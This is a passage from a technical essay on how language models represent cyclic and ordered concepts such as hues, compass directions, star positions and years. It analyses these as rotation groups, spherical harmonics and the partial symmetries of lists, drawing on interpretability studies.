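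These studies show that the 93 colours as a whole are asymmetric, but they don't isolate hue. The colours form a three-dimensional arrangement, so differences in lightness and saturation could cause the asymmetry even if the hue circle were perfectly regular. The choice of colours could also cause it, because a rotation can be an exact symmetry of a set only if it takes every colour in the set to another colour in the set, and there's no reason to expect that of these 93. To test hue alone, researchers would need to run the match many times on a ring of colours with the same lightness and saturation. If hue were symmetric under rotation, the matches would be rotated by each possible number of steps about equally often.

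### Colour loops inside language models

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for the colour circle in the activations of four language models. They used prompts such as "The description of color given as #9B081A", took the activation at the last token in every layer, and compared the distances between the colours' activations with human ratings. At their clearest, the activations formed a loop much like the colour wheel. In LLaMA-3-8B, LLaMA-3.2-3B and Gemma-7B, the match with human ratings peaked at an intermediate layer and then weakened. In Qwen-3-4B, the match recovered briefly in later layers before falling again.

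Singh and Chopra cite Karkada and colleagues' symmetry theory as a unifying explanation for such shapes. But Singh and Chopra measure how closely the models match people, not a regular circle. If people's ratings form an uneven loop, a model with the same uneven loop would score higher than one with a perfect circle.

Colour names also produce *transient* structure. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) studied five text-only models and one that also takes images. They collected names that people had given to colours, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night", and compared the similarities between names in each model with the similarities between colours in CIELAB. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same. With samples of 122 English colour names, the text-only models' scores peaked between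 0.20 and 0.26, usually at the input or the layer after it, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer.

The models' colour geometry matched better across languages than it matched CIELAB. When Loyola and colleagues compared names for the same colours in different languages, the average score was between 0.56 and 0.71 at the input, depending on the model, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 at the output. They conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour, which languages partly share, more than how colours look.

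Names that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", matched CIELAB three to four times as well as names without one, such as "dull teal". Shared words may account for some of this difference. Loyola and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name, so "dark green" and "light green" start out similar because both contain "green". This would also help explain why the peak comes so early. Hex codes share no such words, and a model presumably needs several layers to identify the colour from a code, which would explain why Singh and Chopra's peak comes later.

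Neither study shows that the statistics of colour words are symmetric under rotation. Loyola and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate warm from cool colours, and it reached 96.7% accuracy on activations from Mistral 7B. But such a classifier needs only one direction that divides the hues into two halves. Nobody seems to have published the R² of a table of M* for colour words. A high value is unlikely, because "red", "white" and "blue" often appear together in descriptions of flags, and "orange" is also the name of a fruit.

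### Where the loop bunches up

The most detailed map of a hue loop comes from models that take images as well as text. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B images of coloured shapes in 100 hues, evenly spaced around the HSV circle. For each hue, they averaged the model's activations and subtracted the average over all the images. The hues formed a closed loop, but those that English speakers would call "green" were bunched together.

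Savietto and colleagues also measured something very close to the condition for symmetry. If v(h) is the model's vector for hue h, scaled to length one, they define

g_h(Δ) = v(h) · v(h + Δ)

The function g_h(Δ) is the similarity between hue h and the hue Δ degrees further around. Under rotational symmetry, g_h would be the same for every starting hue h, and the cyclic Fourier prediction would follow from this shared kernel. In the models, g_h depends on the starting hue. It falls slowly around green, where neighbouring hues have similar vectors. On average, similarity falls steadily up to about 90°, reaches a minimum and then rises again in places.

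They attribute the bunching to language, because one word covers a continuous range of greens, though they leave open whether the language model's vocabulary causes it. The HSV circle may explain part of it. Equal HSV steps look smaller near green than near red, so a model that matched human perception perfectly would also bunch the greens. Comparing the loop with CIELAB distances would help separate the two causes. The bunching is unlikely to be specific to one model, since the three models' similarity tables correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

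The unevenness also seems to affect what the models do. In one task, Savietto and colleagues showed a model between 4 and 12 labelled colours and asked which was most similar to another colour. They then tried to predict how strongly the model preferred its answer. Predictions from distances on the HSV circle gave correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, and predictions from similarities between the model's own vectors gave 0.78 to 0.84. A rule based only on HSV distance is exactly symmetric under rotation, so the gap suggests that the departures from symmetry affect the model's confidence. But they assumed that similarity falls linearly with HSV distance, and a better symmetric rule might close some of the gap. The two methods were about equally good at predicting which colour the model chose.

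The models use their colour vectors. The researchers could make a model describe a red rose as blue by replacing the part of each activation that points towards red with an equal amount of blue. Across 300 such changes, tested on real photographs, the success rate was 84.7% in Qwen, 88.4% in InternVL and 95.7% in Gemma. But each change used a separate pair of colours, whereas a test of rotation would need a single operation that turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red.

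### Whether an uneven loop can have rotations

Uneven spacing alone doesn't rule out a rotation group, because the angles on the HSV circle are only labels and we can assign new ones. Suppose f gives each hue h a new angle f(h), spreading out the greens and moving the other hues closer together. Rotation by θ then sends h to the hue whose new angle is f(h) + θ. These rotations combine and reverse as ordinary rotations do, so they are a group action on the hues, but they change the HSV angle of some hues more than others.

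This risks making the claim too easy to satisfy, because we can always choose f so that neighbouring hues are equally similar all the way round any smooth loop, even one shaped like a bean. A stronger test is whether, with the same f, pairs of hues farther apart, such as a quarter of the way round, are also equally similar wherever we start. If they are, the group explains something that we didn't build in. If they aren't, we have only a loop, which is explained just as well by the account of Modell and colleagues, which requires only similarity between nearby points. Savietto and colleagues have the table needed for this test, with 100 hues in each of three models, but they don't report the result.

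Hues differ in lightness, which is a reason to expect failure. Relabelling the hues can change the distances between them but can't make yellow as dark as blue, so no choice of f can remove the asymmetry in a model that represents lightness. A test on hues of equal lightness might go better.

Basic colour words are also unevenly spaced around the hue circle, so their ring is better described as a closed loop than as a case of rotational symmetry. Relabelling works for a continuous range of hues because every rotated hue is still a hue, but a language has only a few basic words for them. Sending "red" to "orange", "orange" to "yellow" and so on round to "purple" and back to "red" preserves the order of the words but not the distances between them. On the HSV circle, the step from "green" to "blue" covers about 120° and the step from "orange" to "yellow" only about 30°. Months don't have this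 problem because the calendar divides the year into nearly equal parts, and nothing comparable divides the hues.

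## Compass directions and positions in the sky

The compass directions divide a circle into equal parts, unlike the basic colour words. North, east, south and west are 90° apart, and the four directions between them halve each gap. Positions in the sky lie on a sphere instead of a circle. Rotation preserves the meaning in both cases, so the symmetry depends on how people write about directions and stars.

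### What a quarter turn would have to preserve

The quarter turns of the compass form the cyclic group Z₄. A 90° turn sends north to east, east to south, south to west and west to north, and it preserves the relation "is a quarter turn clockwise from". Adding reflections gives the eight symmetries of a square. One reflection swaps north with south and leaves east and west in place, and another swaps north with east and south with west. Reflections swap clockwise with anticlockwise, but they preserve "is opposite to".

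If the text statistics are invariant under quarter turns, the ten separate entries of M* for the four words reduce to three values: a word's association with itself, with its neighbours and with its opposite. The table then has the same form as the one for the four seasons, and reflections also leave it unchanged. The north–south and east–west axes must have equal eigenvalues, so the words form a square when plotted on them.

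A smaller group contains only the north–south swap, the east–west swap, the half turn that combines them, and the operation that does nothing. It has no quarter turns, so the compass is only two separate pairs of opposites. Like Palmer's colour operations, this group allows one axis to be much longer than the other, so the words could form a stretched diamond.

English usage gives several reasons to doubt that quarter turns are a symmetry of the compass directions. In the northern hemisphere, north usually means colder and south warmer, while east and west have no consistent link with temperature. "The West" is a group of countries that often includes Australia, and "the Global South" is a group of mostly poorer countries that includes India, which is north of the equator. Turning either phrase by 90° doesn't give a phrase with a similar role. Among place names, Korea, Carolina and Dakota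 each have a northern and a southern version, which fits the north–south swap but not a quarter turn, and West Virginia has no eastern counterpart.

Even perfectly symmetric statistics might not produce a clear ring, because people often mention opposites together, as in "from east to west". This could hide the ring, as it did in the second example with the seasons.

No one seems to have published a table of M* for the compass words or a plot of their embeddings. The closest result is for words like "above" and "below". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers identified such relations almost perfectly from a Llama model's activations, and that the relations lay in a roughly three-dimensional space. But a linear classifier can succeed whether or not the axes have equal length, so these results don't test for quarter-turn symmetry.

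### Rotated worlds

There is more evidence on whether models use the directions symmetrically. Suppose "north" is redefined to mean east, and all the other directions are rotated to match. A model that uses the directions symmetrically would do equally well under any such rotation, while one that has memorised "north is up" would do well only with the usual meanings.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tried this with GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models. Each world was a grid of 0s containing a single 1, and the model had to name the direction of the 1. The prompt included 20 solved examples. For the rotated worlds, they turned all the directions by 90°, 180° or 270° and averaged the results. As a control, they assigned the eight names to directions at random.

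GPT-3 was right 43% of the time in the usual world, 46% in the rotated worlds and 18% in the random one. Guessing among the eight names would give 13%, and the GPT-2 models did no better than that in any of these worlds. In a harder version, the examples covered only part of the compass, such as north, northeast and east, and the questions covered the rest. GPT-3's accuracy was 30% in the usual world, 29% in the rotated worlds and 8% in the random one.

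GPT-3 was therefore not just repeating a memorised link between words and grid positions. But the test doesn't establish that the words themselves have rotational symmetry. A model can succeed in a rotated world if it has learned how the words relate to one another, and rotating even an irregular arrangement preserves those relations. GPT-3 did about as well with rotated colour codes (21%) as with the usual ones (23%), for example, although the hues are unevenly spaced. Failure in a rotated world is more informative, since it shows that the model's use of the directions depends on their orientation.

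*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found many such failures. The researchers described 100 rooms, each with three objects in different directions, and asked four models for the objects' coordinates. The prompt stated which way each direction pointed but gave no solved examples. An answer counted only if it placed all three objects correctly relative to one another, which guessing would achieve about 17% of the time. The table gives the percentage of rooms that each model got right when told to think step by step.

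| Directions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98 | 82 | 85 | 84 |
| North and south swapped | 71 | 66 | 50 | 95 |
| East and west swapped | 23 | 36 | 71 | 80 |
| Turned by 180° | 9 | 29 | 49 | 91 |
| Turned by 90° | 24 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| Turned by 270° | 13 | 22 | 11 | 38 |

GPT-4 had the highest score with the usual directions and the largest drops when the directions changed. When asked for the new coordinates of the four directions, it gave them correctly every time, so its errors came from failing to apply them to the objects.

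PaLM-2's results fit the smaller group. It was about as accurate as usual, or more so, after either swap and after the half turn, all of which keep each pair of opposites on its usual axis. Its accuracy fell by more than half after the quarter turns, which exchange the axes. For the 270° turn, it also often misstated the new directions. The other models' accuracy differed even between the two swaps. Wu and colleagues suggest that swapping north with south often reduces accuracy the least because some graphics software measures height upwards and some downwards, so the models' training data probably included both conventions.

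The two studies' results on rotation differ, possibly because Patel and Pavlick gave 20 examples of the new directions, while Wu and colleagues only described them. Patel and Pavlick also averaged over three rotations, which could hide a difference between half turns and quarter turns.

Some later models were still more accurate for some directions than for others. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025) tested 28 models on up to 5,760 questions about simple scenes, such as which way the lake is from its east shore. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92%. Turning all the directions in a question by the same angle leaves the reasoning unchanged, so a model that respected this symmetry would be equally accurate for every direction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, got 83% right for southeast and 61% for north.

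Nearly all the models did better on the four main directions than on the four between them. This breaks the symmetry under 45° turns but not under 90° turns. Differences among the main directions break the 90° symmetry too. Judging by how much text o1 generated while reasoning, north was the easiest of the four and east the hardest. The model also mistook some directions for others more often than the reverse.

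*Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) found that most models reason well with fixed compass directions but make mistakes when "left" and "right" depend on which way the traveller is facing. After a turn, larger models often calculate the new heading correctly but then continue as if the traveller still faced the original way. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 89% on basic facts about objects and about 23% on questions that required a change of viewpoint.

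However, native speakers who read the same descriptions got none of the viewpoint questions right in any of the eight languages. Such questions may be hard mainly because the reader must remember so much. The tendency to return to the original heading is better evidence of asymmetry, because it means one orientation serves as a default. The compass directions are a torsor, like the weekdays, but maps usually supply a starting point by putting north at the top.

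### From circles to spherical harmonics

Stars keep nearly the same positions relative to one another for centuries, so astronomers treat them as points on an imaginary sphere around the Earth, the celestial sphere. The relevant group is SO(3), the group of all rotations in three dimensions. Rotating the sphere preserves the angle between any two stars. The action on the sphere is transitive, but it is not free, because rotating the sphere about an axis through Sirius leaves Sirius in place.

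The rotation group acts on the sphere, and star names label some of the sphere's points, much as seasonal words label points in the year. The group doesn't strictly act on the names, because a rotation usually carries a star to a point with no named star. The statistics are symmetric if the association between two names depends only on the angle θ between the objects they name, so that M*(x, y) = C(cos θ) for some kernel C.

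On a circle, the eigenfunctions of such a kernel are sines and cosines. On a sphere, they are the spherical harmonics, which are grouped by degree. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the coordinates x, y and z of a point on the sphere. A rotation turns each coordinate into a mixture of all three, so they belong to one irrep and must share an eigenvalue. Plotting them against one another reproduces the sphere. Degree ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 harmonics. The five of degree 2 include xy and x² − y², which vary twice as fast around the sphere as the coordinates do.

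The kernel determines how strong each degree is, through the eigenvalue

λ_ℓ = ½ ∫ C(t) P_ℓ(t) dt, for t from −1 to 1

where t is the cosine of the angle and P_ℓ is a standard polynomial called the Legendre polynomial. The first two are P₁(t) = t and P₂(t) = (3t² − 1)/2. For a simple invented example, take C(t) = ((1 + t)/2)². The association is then 1 for a star with itself, ¼ for stars 90° apart and 0 for stars on opposite sides of the sky. The integral gives λ₁ = 1/6 and λ₂ = 1/30, and all higher degrees vanish. The embedding would consist of a sphere in its three leading dimensions and a weaker pattern in the next five.

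This calculation assumes that the names cover the sphere evenly. Real names are spread slightly unevenly, so Storan and colleagues give more weight to objects in sparsely covered regions.

### The sky in seven models

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) discovered the sphere. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 others, such as the Orion Nebula. They put each name into 25 prompts about what is nearby, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations of seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. Then they fitted a linear map from the leading directions of variation in the activations to positions on the celestial sphere. They left out one object at a time and predicted its position from a map fitted to the rest.

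The predictions were well above chance in every model except OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of the seven tested. At the best layers, they explained up to 65–85% of the variance in position, with a median error as low as 12–21°. A typical constellation has a radius of 10–15°, so the predicted positions are only rough.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich also considered a flat chart whose axes are the celestial equivalents of longitude and latitude. It would put neighbouring stars at opposite edges where longitude jumps from 360° to 0°. They found no sign of that longitude axis in the leading directions. Distance from the centre of the sphere didn't consistently reflect a star's real distance from Earth, though constellations tended to lie further out than stars.

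A linear map to x, y and z can detect only the harmonics of degree 1. Storan and colleagues looked for harmonics of other degrees in the same activations. They averaged each object's activations over the prompts and computed the inner products between objects. For Mistral Large 2, they sorted the pairs of objects into 18 bins of 10° by the angle between them in the sky, then replaced each inner product with the average for its bin. The bin averages explained 49% of the variance in the inner products, compared with 0.2% after shuffling the objects' positions.

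This is lower than the 0.87 for the months and 0.82 for the chords, but the figures aren't directly comparable because those two describe counts and include the diagonal (each word's association with itself), while this one describes activations and excludes the diagonal. Still, half of the variation doesn't depend on the angle alone. Some of it reflects the type of object, because one of the strongest directions in the activations separates stars from constellations.

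The harmonics appeared roughly in the predicted order. The theory predicts three components of degree 1, then five of degree 2 and seven of degree 3. In Mistral Large 2, the first four components were mainly of degree 1 and the next four mainly of degree 2, followed by degree 3. Storan and colleagues attribute the extra component of degree 1 to the direction that separates stars from constellations. Five of the seven models showed this ordering clearly, Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and gpt-oss-120b had no clear order.

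They also compared each object's place in Mistral's activations with its true position on the sphere. The average cosine was 0.92, against 0.12 after shuffling. For degree 2, it was 0.73, against 0.17 after shuffling. In each case, they first searched a slightly larger set of components for the best-matching subspace. They did the same for the shuffled data, so the search can't explain the difference.

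It isn't clear what the models use this map for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked for coordinates directly, the models that reason before answering placed most of the stars and other non-constellation objects within 1° of their true positions, far more accurately than the map would allow. gpt-oss-120b, which has almost no detectable sphere, did so for over 70% of them. Neither study altered the sphere to see whether a model's answers changed.

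### Star guides and general text

If co-occurrence produces the sphere, names of nearby objects should appear together more often than names of distant ones. Storan and colleagues tested this by correlating M* with the cosine of the true angle between objects. In text8, the sample of Wikipedia that showed a clear cycle for the months, the correlation was 0.01, no better than chance.

They attribute this to names with other meanings. Algol is also a programming language, and Mimosa is also a plant and a drink. Famous pairs such as Castor and Pollux appear together, but writers of general text have no reason to mention most neighbouring stars in the same sentence. Text8 contains only 792 mentions of the objects they counted, so a larger sample might reveal a weak pattern. But some single books showed a clear pattern with fewer than 400 mentions.

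They found those books by searching 24 old astronomy books for the pattern. Four showed it, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.45. One was Garrett Serviss's *Astronomy with an Opera-Glass* from 1888. In such guides, the writer leads the reader across the sky from one object to the next, so the order of the text follows the objects' positions. Other kinds of astronomy book didn't show the pattern as well. *Astronomy for Young Folks*, which returns to the same famous objects month after month, had a correlation of −0.08.

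The four guides contain 131,000 words and mention 39 of the objects often enough to count. Embeddings computed from the guides matched the true positions with an average cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 after shuffling. But the researchers had chosen the books for a correlation with the cosine of the angle, the kernel that produces the harmonics of degree 1. The 0.55 is the match for those same harmonics, so the selection partly guarantees it. Degree 2 is a fairer test. The match there was 0.39, while shuffling gave 0.27 on average and reached 0.35 or more in only 5% of cases, so the evidence is weaker but still positive.

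About one of the 24 books would pass a 5% threshold by luck, but all four of these had a chance probability of about 1% or less, so selection alone doesn't explain the pattern. Some star guides do have approximately symmetric statistics, and the symmetry depends on the genre. Finding the symmetry of the months doesn't require such a careful choice of text, because articles on almost any subject contain dates.

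Storan and colleagues argue that the small sample could explain the large gap between 0.55 and 0.92. They assumed the kernel fitted to the guides was exactly right and simulated counts from it 1,000 times. At the guides' actual size, 90% of the simulated cosines fell between 0.27 and 0.56, so 0.55 is a good result for so little text. The simulated cosines reached 0.92 with 32 to 64 times as much text, or roughly 4 to 8 million words. A large language model's training data could easily include that much text about stargazing.

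The simulation shows only that sample size could explain the gap. It assumes perfect symmetry, and the model was also trained on far more general text, in which the pattern seems to be absent. The explanation works only if the model keeps what it learned from stargazing text separate from other uses of the same names.

The effect of the prompts suggests that it does. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced their questions about neighbouring objects in the sky with general prompts, such as "X was first observed by", the sphere almost vanished from the eight leading components. As with "May", context can separate the different uses of a name, and a question about an object's neighbours resembles a sentence from a star guide.

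The result also fits another explanation. The models have learned the coordinates of many stars, probably from catalogues and encyclopedias, and might use them to construct a rough map when prompted about neighbours. The map would reflect the geometry of the sky regardless of which names occur together. To distinguish between the explanations, one could train two models on the same text, removing coordinates for one and star guides for the other.

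Compass words may depend on genre in a similar way. A trail guide is likely to mention all four directions in much the same role, while a news report about "the West" is not. Cohn and Blackwell found that o1 did best on questions about hiking, and they suggest that compass directions may appear more often in writing about hiking than in writing about walking. Separate tables of M* for trail guides and news would show whether the quarter-turn symmetry holds in either genre.

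## Years, scales and maps

Months, hues and stars lie on circles and spheres, which have no edges. But a list of years has a first and a last year, a scale from cold to hot has a last word at each end, and a country has borders. Any shift moves some members of these families past an edge, so the shifts can't form a group that acts on them. The learned geometry can still be regular. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth open curves for ages and the letters of the alphabet.

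### Shifts that run off the end

On a list of the years from 1900 to 1999, "one year later" sends 1900 to 1901 and 1998 to 1999, but the year after 1999 isn't on the list. Sending 1999 back to 1900 would give an action of the cyclic group Z₁₀₀, but 1900 isn't one year later than 1999, and writers have little reason to mention the two years together.

The list does have a partial action. Each shift applies only to the years that it keeps on the list, and the shift of 0 leaves every year in place. If two shifts can be applied to a year in turn, their sum takes it to the same year. But the sum can sometimes be applied when the two shifts in turn cannot. Shifts of +5 and −5 add up to 0, which applies to 1997, but applying +5 first would give 2002, which is not on the list.

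Lawson's *Inverse Semigroups, The Theory Of Partial Symmetries* covers an algebra for operations like these, on the premise that groups don't capture every aspect of symmetry. *Introduction to inverse semigroups* (Lawson, 2023) defines a partial symmetry as a one-to-one matching between two parts of a structure that preserves the structure. In an inverse semigroup, every operation s has exactly one partner s⁻¹ such that applying s, then s⁻¹, then s has the same effect as applying s alone, and the same holds with s and s⁻¹ exchanged. "One year later" and "one year earlier" are partners. Applying "one year later" and then "one year earlier" leaves 1900 to 1998 in place but loses 1999, so the result is a partial do-nothing operation. Lawson proves that an inverse semigroup is a group exactly when only one of its operations gives the same result when repeated. In a group, that operation is the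 one that leaves everything in place. The shifts of a list generate many partial do-nothing operations, so they don't form a group.

The statistics respect the partial action if M*(x + s, y + s) = M*(x, y) whenever all four years are on the list. This condition is weaker than invariance under a group, especially for long gaps. The 99 pairs of neighbouring years must all have the same association, but only one pair is 99 years apart, so the condition does not constrain it.

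### Five years by hand

Suppose the association of two years halves with each year between them:

| | 1901 | 1902 | 1903 | 1904 | 1905 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 1902 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1903 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1904 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1905 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each diagonal is constant, so this is a Toeplitz matrix. It isn't circulant, because the row for 1902 would then have to start with 0.0625, the last entry of the row for 1901, and it starts with 0.5. The argument that the shuffle matrix Q commutes with M* therefore fails, but only at the edges. If Q moves every year forward by one and drops the last, Q M* and M* Q differ only in the row for 1901 and the column for 1905.

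Compare five words on a ring, with an association of 0.5 for neighbours and 0.25 for the other pairs:

| | Ring of five | List of five years |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.50, 0.90, 0.90, 0.35, 0.35 | 2.26, 1.23, 0.69, 0.46, 0.36 |
| Turn per step of the slowest sine wave | 72° | 50.2° |
| Sum of each word's row | 2.5 for every word | 1.94 at the ends, 2.5 in the middle |

Because the ring has a group symmetry, we know before measuring any association that each wave completes a whole number of cycles around it, that the eigenvalues come in pairs, and that no word has a special place. On the list of years, the slowest sine wave completes 0.70 of a cycle in five steps, and this figure depends on how fast the association fades. No two eigenvalues are equal, and the middle year differs from the end years.

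Reading the list backwards leaves the table unchanged, so one true symmetry remains. Reversal and the identity operation form a group of two elements, but like Palmer's colour operations, this group never forces two components to share an eigenvalue.

After the average embedding is subtracted, the years' coordinates on the two largest components are (−0.62, 0.43), (−0.48, −0.15), (0, −0.56), (0.48, −0.15) and (0.62, 0.43). The years lie in order along a U.

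### Waves that don't have to close

Karkada and colleagues solved the general case for a long, evenly spaced list with an exponential kernel. They scale the list to run from −1 to 1 and write C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ). A component φ must keep its shape when the kernel blurs it, which is an integral equation. The exponential has the convenient property that a combination of φ and its second derivative undoes the blurring. Applying this to both sides turns the equation into

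φ″ = −k²φ

apart from a constant that comes from subtracting the average. The solutions are sines and cosines, and the edges determine which values of k are possible. A wave on a list doesn't have to join up with itself, as one on a ring does, but it has to meet a condition on its slope at each end, which gives

sine waves: tan k = −σk

cosine waves: tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²)

For σ = 2, the three slowest waves complete 0.58, 1.02 and 1.53 cycles over the list. Their amplitudes follow the same formula as those of the months, with k in place of πn, so slow waves are again the largest. With the partial symmetry, the components are still waves and the kernel still relates their size to their frequency, but the frequencies now depend on σ.

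### Years on Wikipedia, states on a map

Karkada and colleagues tested this on the years from 1700 to 2020, using the same Wikipedia counts as for the months. The association between years roughly followed an exponential after they added a constant to account for negative values between distant years. Subtracting the average embedding removes the constant's effect. The embeddings formed an open curve, and plotting one component against another gave approximately the predicted Lissajous curves.

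The curves have kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has many articles about those wars, so the war years are more strongly associated with each other than other years the same distance apart. In activations from Gemma 2 2B, for prompts such as "In the year 1776", the years also formed an open curve, but 1735, 1835 and 1935 had unusually similar activations. The model processes years digit by digit, so some of its geometry reflects spelling rather than time.

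The researchers chose where this list starts and ends, and nothing in Wikipedia or English requires it to start in 1700. Choosing 1900 to 2020 instead would not change any year's embedding, but it would change the components, because researchers compute those from the chosen years alone. Karkada and colleagues found that the general shape doesn't depend much on the choice. The frequencies, though, depend on the chosen years as well as the model, whereas the calendar fixes the set of twelve months.

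For maps, they used the 48 contiguous US states. In their theoretical table, the association between two states falls exponentially with the distance between their centres. They picked the formula's two constants by eye, but report that the choice hardly affects the predicted patterns. The leading components vary slowly across the map. They found similar patterns in Wikipedia embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they left out the largest component because it separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from the rest.

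This is good evidence that geography shapes the embeddings, but weak evidence of symmetry. The states differ in size and shape, so moving the map 300 miles east puts almost no state's centre on another's, and a partial action that maps so few states to others barely constrains the statistics. The theoretical table uses only distance, and many functions that fall smoothly with distance would make the slow patterns the largest.

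### Why a straight line can read the date

Gurnee and Tegmark had earlier shown that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, can recover the dates of events and the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. Such a probe can work even on a curve that bends through many dimensions, though this may seem odd.

It works because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. The slowest waves contribute most to this approximation and are also the largest components of the embedding. In the five-year example, the first component accounts for 96% of the variance in the date.

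Karkada and colleagues proved a bound for the periodic case, assuming that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. For a long one-dimensional cycle and the r largest components, the squared error, as a share of the total variance, is at most about

12 / (π²(r − 1))

Doubling the number of components therefore roughly halves the bound. For a two-dimensional map, the bound falls only as 1/√r, so halving it takes about four times as many components.

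A cycle is the harder case because its coordinate has to jump somewhere, as from December (12) to January (1), and smooth waves fit jumps poorly. On a long cycle, the slowest sine wave accounts for only 61% of the coordinate's variance.

An experiment tested the decoding on the embeddings of years from 1900 to 2020, repeatedly training a probe on 60 of them and testing it on the others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate until the probe had as many components as training examples. At that point the probe could fit all the training examples exactly, and the test error rose sharply. These results don't require the steps between years to be equal. One component that rises steadily with the date is enough to estimate the year roughly.

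### Horseshoes without groups

Statisticians knew about the U shape long before language models. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied 669 roll-call votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. They measured the distance d between two members by how often the two voted differently, converted it to 1 − exp(−d), and applied multidimensional scaling. The members formed two horseshoes, one for each party.

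To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues placed the members of one party at equal intervals along a line from left to right. The two leading components were then sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), for positions x from 0 to 1. These complete 0.58 and 1.02 cycles, the same as in the example with σ = 2, and the equations are identical once we allow for the length of the line. The open curve of years is a horseshoe, and the mathematics of this shape predates its application to language models by 18 years.

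They also point out that their matrix is "totally positive", which means that every square submatrix has a determinant of zero or more. Standard theory then lets us choose one leading component that rises steadily along the list and another that has a single peak or trough, so plotting one against the other always gives a horseshoe. This holds however unevenly we space the points on the line, because exp(−distance) remains totally positive.

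U-shaped curves, or horseshoes, also appear when archaeologists put finds in order and when ecologists compare sites at different altitudes. So a U-shaped curve in a language model shows that the concepts have an order and that similarity decreases with distance along that order, but it isn't evidence of invariance under shifts.

The faster components are more informative about whether the steps are equal. With equal steps and an exponential kernel, they are waves that cross zero at regular intervals, except near the ends. If the steps are unequal, the crossings are closer together where the steps are large. The Lissajous curves from Wikipedia therefore support the partial symmetry in a way that the horseshoe alone doesn't.

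### When recent years are further apart

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* uses metric spaces instead of groups. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, a set with a distance between any two members. They assume that the model represents the members as a continuous curve or surface, and that the cosine similarity between the representations of nearby members falls with the distance between those members in the same way everywhere. They prove that, under these assumptions, lengths along the representation are proportional to lengths in the metric space. For years, this means that their distances as concepts should determine their relative distances along the curve.

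They tested this on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2 small. The years were almost perfectly in order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than earlier ones. Distances along the curve therefore matched differences in log(2019 − year) much better than differences in years, with a correlation of 0.99 on the log scale. GPT-2 was released in 2019. On the log scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

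"One year later" is therefore not even a partial symmetry of this geometry, though "twice as long before 2019" might be. Equal distances on a logarithmic scale correspond to equal ratios, so doubling the time before 2019 moves every year by the same distance, as long as the result stays on the list. But Modell and colleagues chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so, as with relabelled hues, the better test is whether similarity over longer gaps also depends only on the new distance. They scored this dependence at 0.84, where 1 would mean that the distance determines the similarity exactly.

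This scale gives the present a special place, unlike any symmetry of the calendar. People may write about recent years in more detail and group earlier ones into decades or eras, which would stretch the recent end of the scale. It isn't clear why Wikipedia embeddings space years more evenly than GPT-2 does. The studies used different texts, models and ranges of years, so the difference may not come from any one of these.

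In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) compared candidate shapes. For each shape, they looked for a linear projection of the activations that reproduced its distances, then scored the fit on held-out examples. They used prompts such as "Emma was born on the day Pius X became Pope", with events from 1900 to 2000. In one model, a semicircle with equal steps scored highest, followed by a semicircle with logarithmic steps and then a straight line. This favours equal steps, but they warn that the scores of different shapes are often close.

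The shape also depended on the question. Calendar dates fitted a circle best when the model had to put them in order, but fitted separate clusters best when it had to pick out a season. Across the tasks, adding noise to the directions that contained the shape made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random directions had almost no effect. The models evidently use those directions, but this doesn't show that they calculate a later date by moving along a curve, and the weekday experiments are a reason to be cautious about assuming so.

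### Hot and cold

Graded adjectives are harder than years, because nothing like a calendar fixes their positions. "One step hotter" could send "cold" to "cool", "cool" to "warm" and "warm" to "hot", which preserves the order of the words. But the steps aren't obviously equal, since going from "cool" to "warm" crosses the neutral point and going from "warm" to "hot" doesn't.

Associations between temperature words could still depend on distance if the steps between the words were unequal. To test this, we could place "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm", "hot" and "boiling" along a line, choose the five gaps freely, and check whether a single falling curve fits the associations of all 15 pairs. The test could fail, because adjusting five gaps can't fit 15 arbitrary numbers. Karkada and colleagues mention temperature only as a concept for which other researchers have found a curve, and they don't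 measure how often temperature words co-occur.

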